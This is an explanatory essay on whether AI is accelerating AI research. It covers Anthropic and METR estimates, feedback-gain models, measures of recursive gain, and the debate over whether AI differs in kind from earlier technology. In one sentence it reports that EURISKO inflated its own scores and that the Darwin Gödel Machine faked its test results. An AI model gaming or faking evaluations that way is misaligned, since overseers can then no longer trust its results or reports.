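凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks taken from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude assigned the level.

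Anthropic's model rated its own contribution. Even if the model is unbiased, it worked from written records, which can leave out the thinking people do before they write a prompt. Someone who spends a morning working out what to ask for and a minute asking may look like a supervisor in those records.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also has to do with where the threshold for leading a task is set. If Claude was already doing most of the steps in many tasks in February, but needed slightly too much guidance to count as leading, a modest improvement could have moved all of them past the threshold at once. The 26% also doesn't measure how much human work Claude has replaced, because someone still has to request an AL4 task and check the result, which could take longer than doing a small task by hand.

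OpenAI has also used thresholds. In its September report, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents that need as much help as those in the report can still be useful, but "automated" suggests more independence than the data show.

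OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 System Card (2026), a safety report on its newest models, in November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical commentary, quotes the report's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not meet it. OpenAI responded to Astra's classification with closer monitoring and extra checks on the model's behaviour, which gives it some reason not to announce such a result lightly. But the classification records only whether a model meets the threshold, so it doesn't indicate how much better Astra will make the next model.

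Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. The evaluators could then rate a sample of the same tasks themselves and ask the people who did them how much of the work Claude did.

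## How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic rates Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI R&D, and Claude writes most of the company's code. We can't infer from either figure how much sooner the next model will arrive, because AI can take over most of a job and still speed up the whole job by much less than we might expect.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI takes over 80 of them and works ten times as fast as people did. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours. That is about 3.6 times as fast, not ten. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, which is 5 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

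1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Once AI is fast, giving it a larger share of the work helps more than making it faster. If AI did 90% of a 100-hour project at ten times human speed, the project would take 19 hours, compared with 20 hours if AI did 80% of it instantly.

This example keeps the mix of work fixed, but researchers can change it. When code takes less work to produce, they can write more of it and try things they would once have skipped. In a July note, Kwa (2026) asked what the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies about research. Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He accepts that eight times the code isn't eight times the research, but in all his economic models, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. To see how this could happen, suppose that output depends equally on code and on everything else, so that it equals the square root of their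 product. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much output.

Kwa's result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. This is doubtful, because Anthropic itself warns that the eightfold figure overstates productivity. Kwa also notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that his mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by another person.

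Even if researchers get twice as much done, models may not improve twice as fast. Researchers also need chips to run experiments on, and each advance may be harder to find than the last.

### A graph of the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw these influences as a graph. An arrow runs from each quantity to whatever it affects. Each arrow has a strength, called an *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1%. Three quantities form the main loop:

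- *Algorithmic efficiency* rises when developers can reach the same level of ability with less computing. If they need only a third as much, efficiency has tripled.
- *Capability* is how well the resulting models perform. It depends on algorithmic efficiency and on the computing that goes into training.
- *Research effort* combines human researchers, AI systems that do research, and computing for experiments.

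Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. We find the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. For example, if a 1% rise in one quantity raises the next by 2%, and each 1% rise in that raises a third by 0.3%, then the original 1% rise increases the third by 0.6%.

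The stock of existing algorithms also affects how easily researchers find new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a 1% larger stock of ideas has raised the rate of discovery by well under 1%, so steady growth has required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in a term called the *return to research*, which is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that comes with each 1% of growth in research effort. Progress then speeds up on its own if

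return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the numbers of people and chips stayed the same.

The product on the left is k, the feedback gain for AI research, where improvement is measured in algorithmic efficiency. As before, a steady k below 1 multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − k).

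Full automation does not guarantee that k is above 1. AI could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues had estimates for two of the three terms. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the numbers of researchers and chips. Because efficiency grew about as fast as these inputs, they set the return to research at 1.

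The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures AI capability by combining many tests into one scale. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score, so a 1% gain adds about 0.065 points.

Hardly any data exist on how much research effort rises as AI models become more capable. By one calculation, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to raise research effort by about 15% for a 1% gain in efficiency to lead to another 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

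They then roughly estimated the actual response. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A productivity gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives that fourfold increase. Dividing 9% by the required 15% gives a k of about 0.6.

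The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. If AI had only doubled research effort, the gain would have been 4.4% per point and k would be about 0.3, similar to the rough figure for chip design.

Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve also differ widely. Keeping the other values the same gives the following results.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | k if AI quadrupled research effort | k if AI doubled it |
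|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 times (the value they used) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With the highest estimate and the fourfold figure, the feedback would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the same progress takes that much more effort, the return to research is lower, and so is k.

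Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. A single estimate of the speedup for 2025 and 2026 may therefore be too low for the most recent models.

The calibration also leaves out money. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This loop is slower, and for now it depends heavily on investors, but it adds to the total feedback.

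### Acceleration on a narrow front

The main loop requires only the abilities that help AI improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these *narrow* capabilities and contrast them with *broad* capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could keep getting better at making training efficient while improving much more slowly at work in a hospital or law firm.

They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI improves fastest where it can check its answers easily, as in software and mathematics. Narrow progress could still lead to broader gains. For example, a system used only to raise a benchmark score might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful in almost every field.

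If AI speeds up only part of AI research, the acceleration might stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making it free would save only another $5 million. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some processes also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast.

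The computing needed for experiments could also slow progress. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If AI proposes ten times as many ideas but the company has the same number of chips, most of the ideas will have to wait. Better judgement about which ideas to test would help, but researchers don't know how far it could replace computing. One study tried to estimate this from changes in the prices of labour and computing, but its results were inconclusive.

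### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on public data. Meanwhile, between 12 August and 29 October 2026, others at METR examined Anthropic's internal records. They published the results on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic had invited METR to make the assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. METR takes no payment for such assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

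The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing, staff numbers, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the central result that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year, they were now gaining about 19.

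After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Before the investigation, they would have found a large acceleration surprising because they expected diminishing returns and a continued dependence on computing power. Their change of mind adds some weight to the result because they had seen evidence that the public hasn't.

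Including unreleased models affects this result. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October without releasing them.

The comparison also has limits. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, write that the acceleration might apply to "well-specified" tasks, which software or another AI model can grade, but not to messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. However, METR noted that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated growth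 in real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the same figure. Rodriguez says new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but could not explain why it lasted. METR thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

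The argument in the public version is mostly by elimination. This is weaker than directly comparing research with and without AI, because the effect of any cause the investigators overlooked would be attributed to AI.

The interviews and surveys provide some direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This could fit with a doubling in the pace of progress. Under the formula at the start of this section, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast.

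Staff estimates may also be too high. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing of questions, and earlier research showing that people find such estimates difficult. Similar doubts apply to the 12-fold figure, which comes partly from informal Slack polls.

Outsiders can't easily check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In his statement, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

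Anthropic was also about to list its shares, and investors might like to hear that its progress had doubled. But the result brought the company closer to a threshold at which it had promised stronger safeguards.

### Anthropic's twofold test

That threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions:

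1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The automation of AI R&D plausibly explains this, rather than more computing or other inputs.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research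 group says*.

In September, Anthropic still had not found a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. By early November, the company was warning potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold.

Anthropic's test and METR's estimate don't measure quite the same thing.

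| | Anthropic's test | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of progress | Capabilities overall | Well-specified tasks |
| Earlier rate for comparison | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Role of AI | Plausibly explains the doubling | Explains most of the acceleration |

The size of the speedup depends on the earlier rate used for comparison. If models gained 10 points a year in METR's comparison period but 12 a year in Anthropic's fastest earlier period, a current rate of 20 would be double METR's earlier rate but only two-thirds higher than Anthropic's.

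Whether the second condition is met also depends on how it is read. If the pace rises from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it from 1 to 1.8. That falls short if AI must double the pace by itself, but is enough if the pace must double and AI must be the main reason. Cotra reads the policy in the second way and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR, but she didn't take part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

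METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. All these estimates, from 1.5 to 2, fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The evidence doesn't show exactly when Anthropic reached 2, but it suggests that AI is speeding up the company's research substantially.

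### What a doubling implies about k

A steady k of 0.5 is enough to double the pace, so a doubled pace doesn't necessarily mean that runaway progress has begun. If AI alone has raised the pace from 1 to 1.8, and the pace has settled there, then k is about 0.44, which is between the two estimates from Cunningham and colleagues' model, 0.3 and 0.6.

However, the rate may not have settled, because progress would also pass through a doubling on its way up if k were above 1. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether the pace keeps rising when the numbers of people and chips grow no faster than before. One year of data isn't enough to show this, although METR remarked that some growth rates had recently risen again, which suggests that the pace hasn't levelled off.

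The staff's estimates also suggest that k may be rising. At 15% per ECI point, productivity doubles in about five points. If Anthropic's best internal model is five points or less above Mythos 5, a doubling in self-reported productivity would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition. But self-reported productivity at individual tasks is a poor measure of total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.

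METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this, because new information had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times.

Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Whether it does is disputed, and the extrapolation fails if k stays below 1.

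### Whether software could accelerate without new chips

In 2025, Forethought studied what would happen at a later stage, if AI took over all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends mainly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, it arrives sooner than the last one. This happens when r is above 1. Forethought's range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next two take:

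| r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 283 days | 800 days |
| 1 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 1.2 | 89 days | 79 days |
| 3.6 | 61 days | 37 days |

So the range includes both a rapid slowdown and an explosion. The central value gives an acceleration, but a fairly gentle one at first.

Forethought's r is the same quantity as the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' model, where they set it at 1, on the boundary. In the case Forethought considers, r also equals k, because research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. Today's k is probably lower because people still do part of the research.

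A fixed supply of chips could also limit progress in a way that r doesn't capture. Many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an improved algorithm has no effect until developers have enough computing power to take advantage of it, so better software alone eventually stops helping. They add that researchers may have found such algorithms because they were planning larger training runs. With a fixed number of chips, researchers might look for different ones.

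### Naam and Lambert on the obstacles

Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that Intel's feedback loop did not produce an explosion. In September 2026, he estimated that the feedback in AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to cause one. If an explosion requires a k of 1, this would put today's k between 0.1 and 0.2.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller gap. Research effort would need to respond to capability only about 1.7 times as strongly, or 3.4 times if AI has doubled research effort instead of quadrupling it. METR's later results also fit poorly with Naam's estimate, because a steady k of 0.2 would speed up progress by only 25%, just below the bottom of METR's range. Naam could still be right if much of the acceleration came from causes other than AI, or if the acceleration is limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

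Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, emphasises friction in self-improvement. In Cunningham and colleagues' graph, friction would weaken the arrows. For instance, a more capable model adds less to research effort if people have to spend longer checking its work. METR's failure to find a serious bottleneck is some evidence against heavy friction in the next year, but friction can build up from many small delays, none of which is a serious bottleneck on its own.

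Some friction is deliberate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an essay of 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. He announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. The rule exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts. Even if Anthropic applies the rule strictly, the delay slows progress by lengthening each cycle but leaves k the same, because the new model is just as useful after the two weeks.

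### Measuring recursive gain

Estimates based on the pace of progress can be misleading because the pace also rises when companies simply put in more work. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind proposes a measure that accounts for this, called *recursive gain*. A system has positive recursive gain if the successor it helps build can make a next improvement of similar size with less work than the original system needed, or a bigger one with the same resources and information. Under Sunehag's definition, recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next.

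On this definition, progress can accelerate without any recursive gain. Suppose a model uses 1,000 units of computing to make training 10% more efficient, and its successor needs 1,200 units for the next 10%. If the company gives the successor 5,000 units, it may finish much sooner, even though each improvement now takes more computing. Sunehag likewise argues that total computing per improvement can rise while human effort per improvement falls, which speeds up progress if a shortage of human effort was holding it back. OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards running coding models could have had this effect.

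To measure recursive gain, a company would have to give two successive models the same kind of improvement to make, with the same information, and count the computing used to run each model and its experiments, as well as the time people spend directing and checking it. Anthropic's test of how much models can speed up training code meets part of this standard, because every model starts from the same code. But the task is small and its starting point is fixed, and a model that does better on it may not be better at improving the most advanced models, where developers have already used the easy ideas.

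The test would therefore need to include the old model's performance on the new problem. In the example above, suppose the old model would have needed 1,500 units for the second 10%. The successor needs only 1,200, so it is better at the job and k is above zero. But the first 10% took 1,000 units, so progress with fixed resources is still slowing down, and k is below 1. If the successor needed only 900 units, progress would be speeding up.

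A company could run this comparison by randomly assigning older and newer models to similar research projects and recording the staff time and computing each project used. Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much extra capability improves researchers' productivity. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research, and they ask the companies to publish it.

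## Whether AI differs in kind or only in degree

The reasons people give for thinking that AI breaks with earlier technology fit together into one argument:

1. Earlier technologies did no design work of their own.
2. AI can do every part of designing its successor, including deciding what to improve.
3. In doing so, AI improves the very ability that does the improving.
4. Human thought is the scarcest input to AI research, and AI can supply it in as many copies as there are chips to run them.
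5. So progress will accelerate as it never has before.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the claim that AI is a different kind of technology. Steps 4 and 5 add the claim that this will lead to a great deal of progress, and they could be wrong even if the first three are right.

### People and tools designing together

Vinding rejects step 1. He argues that people have always designed new tools with the help of existing ones, including the latest, so human ingenuity is only one component of the system, though it plays many roles. Computer programs already make calculations and illustrations that no person could make, and engineers in almost every field depend on them. He concludes that superhuman abilities have been helping to build further superhuman abilities for some time, and that this has led to continued growth without an explosion.

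The economist W. Brian Arthur similarly based a theory of technology on the idea that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Robin Hanson's version, in which each invention builds on earlier ones, as the steam engine built on gears and the railway built on the steam engine. Tim Tyler, commenting on Hanson's 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, pointed out that computers were doing more of the design work for each new generation of computers. But even Tyler expected a dramatic change once people were no longer involved.

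Tools also affect what designers can think of. The science-fiction author Ted Chiang (2021), in *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter*, calls Arabic numerals a cognitive tool. To multiply 47 by 36, we can add 40 × 36 (1,440) and 7 × 36 (252) to get 1,692. This is much harder with XLVII and XXXVI. Someone who knows only Roman numerals is no less intelligent, but would probably not attempt a design that needed thousands of such multiplications.

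Drawing helps in a different way, by prompting new ideas. In a 1997 study, Masaki Suwa and Barbara Tversky asked practising architects and architecture students to sketch designs for an art museum. They then showed the participants videos of themselves sketching and asked what they had been thinking. The participants had noticed features of their own drawings and got further ideas from them. When the practising architects turned their attention to a new part of a sketch, they explored related thoughts more extensively than the students did.

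A pencil can help an architect have ideas for a museum, but most people would still say that the architect designed it. The fact that a pencil draws nothing on its own isn't enough to justify this view, because an architect with no tools couldn't design a modern museum either, so both are necessary.

A more useful test is whether a person or a tool chose among the possible designs. A different architect with the same pencil would have drawn a different museum. In chip design, engineers specify what a circuit must do and software picks one arrangement out of billions, so a different program would have produced a different arrangement. By this test, ploughs, steam engines and lathes did no design work, but compilers, EURISKO and chip-layout programs did. Step 1 is therefore true of machinery but false of computing. If design work marks a break in the history of technology, the break came decades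 before present AI.

### Deciding what counts as better

Step 2 is harder to assess because people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described two extremes in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). At one extreme, a language model suggests many small changes to an AI system, and software tests them and keeps the ones that work. Researchers have had systems like this for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas improve AI. A company that announced an AI-built successor could mean either, or anything in between.

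*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* also distinguishes an "easy" version of self-improvement from a "hard" one. In the easy version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In the hard version, an AI system changes its own structure while keeping the same memories and goals. Step 2 requires only the easy version.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews 1,250 papers and classifies systems by how much people are still involved and by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its training, the way it evaluates results, or the research process itself). The term "self-improvement" covers both a chatbot that corrects its own draft and a system that runs its own research programme, but only the second comes close to step 2.

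In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He quotes a survey's remark that every improvement loop is a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment." For example, developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as coding tasks with tests, and the training makes attempts similar to the successful ones more likely. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but he argues that progress on checkable tasks doesn't mean models are improving in the other ways self-improvement would require.

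The answer to Salvaggio's question affects whether step 2 is true. If the self is a language model, it gets a lot of help, because people choose many of the problems and write many of the tests. If the self is a whole AI company, including its staff, it does improve itself. But Naam argued that Intel does too, and people don't generally consider Intel a new kind of technology.

Research offers fewer checkable answers than coding. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions from papers that people had written but not yet published. Narayanan, whose group ran the project, explains that the agents couldn't look up the answers, and that the papers' human authors had thought about the problems for months and could judge the results well. According to Salvaggio, the agents didn't change course even when an approach was obviously failing. He compares them to a microphone that picks up its own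 loudspeaker until people hear only noise.

The comparison to a microphone that picks up little except its own output is too strong for AI research as a whole, because an agent gets information from outside whenever it runs an experiment. For example, whether a training method makes a model predict unseen text better doesn't depend on what the agent expected. The comparison fits best where a model judges its own work and nothing else checks the result.

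Setting goals may also take less work than it seems. A company could tell its AI to improve a model's predictions and leave the instruction unchanged for years. Judging whether a better score is a real improvement is harder. EURISKO's rules inflated their own scores, and the Darwin Gödel Machine faked its test results. Narayanan thinks this kind of evaluation is very hard to automate, and he expects people to do more of it as AI does more of the building. He compares the change to the move from rowing boats to ships, whose crews no longer row but have many specialised jobs in steering and navigation.

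Narayanan also thinks people should not hand this work over even if they can. He thinks that if AI reviewed scientific papers, for instance, people would give up control over the direction of research. People might therefore choose to keep directing AI research long after AI became able to do it, in which case step 2 would be true of AI's abilities but not of how people use it.

In an earlier conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside AI companies and finding AI systems that worked as team leaders, made purchasing decisions and moved large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views about AI's likely effects. In September 2026, Anthropic rated none of its AI research as fully automated, which falls short of the scenario Cotra described.

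### Improving the ability that does the improving

Better engines did not make engineers better at thinking about engines. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Vinding quotes, expect AI to be different because an AI that improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving." Yudkowsky explained in 2008 why this should matter so much. He described five levels, in which each level affects everything below it:

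| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Evolution, which produced the brain's wiring |
| Cognitive | The brain's own methods of processing information, which people can't observe in themselves |
| Metaknowledge | Science, as a way of using the brain well |
| Knowledge | How much weight steel can support |
| Object | Building a particular bridge |

Changes near the top have larger effects because they spread downwards. A better design for one bridge improves that bridge, but knowing more about steel can improve every steel bridge. Better scientific methods can improve knowledge of steel and everything else. People have made enormous changes to the lower three levels and hardly any to the upper two. Yudkowsky complained that Engelbart's mouse "isn't recursive enough".

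In a later example, Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This programming problem would ordinarily belong at the bottom level of the table, but solving it can also affect the top level if the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory. The AI can then switch to the new algorithm and get better at every problem it works on, including the next improvement to its memory.

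Hanson replied by asking why the name "recursive" should be reserved "only for changes to our mental architecture". He thought that many important innovations had let people change something they had previously just inherited, and that each of these opened up more ways to improve everything else. Plant breeding would be an example, because it let people deliberately change crops they had once taken as they found them. Hanson added that this could raise the overall rate of growth, but that such rises had been very rare.

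Yudkowsky later answered that inventing farming, which feeds more inventors, is a different process from rewriting one's own code. He thought people should accept this before arguing whether the two would have similar results. Hanson responded that anything new can look either unprecedented or like another example of something familiar, depending on which of its features we emphasise.

Yudkowsky is right that the processes differ, but his levels don't establish what follows from the difference. They indicate how widely an improvement spreads, not how large it is or how much harder it makes the next one to find. A change to an AI's memory might help with every task but make it only 1% better at each, whereas a new scientific method might double the rate of progress in one field. Improvements near the top probably have a higher feedback gain, k, than a better plough, but the table gives no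 reason to think k reaches 1.

Present AI does reach the top level, but indirectly. Training shapes a language model much as evolution shaped the brain, and AI agents now help to design training methods. However, these agents improve a successor rather than themselves, and the improvement may be mainly in cost. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to bring large gains in speed and efficiency because these are easy to measure. He is much more doubtful about creativity, which researchers hardly know how to test.

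Chiang argues that extra speed would not be enough for an AI to build a smarter one. He imagines an AI as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times as fast for a year. At 1,000 lines of code a day for the equivalent of a century, it would write about 36 million lines, fewer than the 45 million in Windows XP. That would be impressive, but building a smarter AI would take a major research breakthrough, which an average programmer might never make however long they had.

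This objection is a good one if AI progress depends on breakthroughs. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes that add up. A fast worker of ordinary ability could contribute many of those changes.

Chiang also doubts that greater intelligence brings the ability to create still greater intelligence. No one with an IQ of 130 or 160 has found a way to raise someone else's from 70 to 100. Even if a person with an IQ of 300 could raise other people's, they might only get them to 200, and the process would stop there. The comparison with people is weak, because nobody can rewrite a brain, whereas developers regularly turn less capable AI models into more capable ones. But Chiang's second point applies to AI too, because a system can be very good at improving other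 systems and still be unable to produce one better than itself.

### Whether thought is the scarcest input

The AI researcher François Chollet denied step 4 in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", writing that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but had only ordinary computers to experiment on. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast, while making the computers a thousand times as fast instead would probably speed up progress by a factor of five at most.

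We can check these guesses with the formula for a project whose mix of work stays the same. Progress could be 50 times as fast only if thinking took up about 98% of the time. Faster computers could then save only the other 2%, far too little for a fivefold speedup, which would require computing to take up about 80% of the time. The guesses are therefore hard to reconcile unless researchers change how they work, and Yudkowsky does assume that the fast thinkers would run smaller experiments. His answer to Chollet depends on how far thought can replace computing in AI research, which remains unknown.

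Other inputs could also run short. Vinding names hardware and energy, and Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, mentions "data and compute bottlenecks" in *RSI Is the New AGI*.

Narayanan is more concerned with limits outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology*, his essay with Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy gradually because people and organisations take decades to adapt. Their main precedent is electricity. At first, factory owners only replaced their steam engines with electric power, which brought little benefit. It took about 40 years to work out how to rearrange factories around power that could be delivered wherever it was needed.

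In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argued that this limits AI development as well as its use. An AI agent that books flights has to learn from mistakes on real bookings, which takes time, and customers may not want to be part of the experiment. The delay is much longer in medicine, where Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, however quickly a computer finds a promising drug.

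Cotra answered that AI companies might not need to wait for any of this, because they could use AI almost entirely to improve AI and train it on code, games and simulated tasks. If the resulting skills carried over to messier work, the rest of the world would see little change for a while and then a great deal at once. Narayanan agreed that this kind of transfer would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. So the delays that he and Kapoor describe are good evidence that AI will change hospitals and law firms slowly, but weaker evidence about AI research, where most experiments need only computers.

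Copying an AI agent is less useful if people can't predict when it will fail. Narayanan points out that an agent with a 70% success rate might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. In the first case, a company could give those tasks to a thousand copies without supervision. In the second, someone would have to check everything, so human attention would still be scarce. His group tested models that three leading AI companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points. However, the tests used general tasks, and software can do some of the checking in AI research.

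Copies also tend to think alike. Suppose ten researchers each have a 10% chance of spotting a flaw in an experiment. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them spots it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Ten copies of an AI could achieve little more than one if they all have the same blind spots, a problem Salvaggio raises about groups of agents that come from the same training. Chiang gives a human example. James Watson and Francis Crick worked for decades after they published the structure of DNA in 1953, but other people made the later breakthroughs in DNA research. Chiang suspects that AI versions of the two men, running a hundred times as fast, would have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did.

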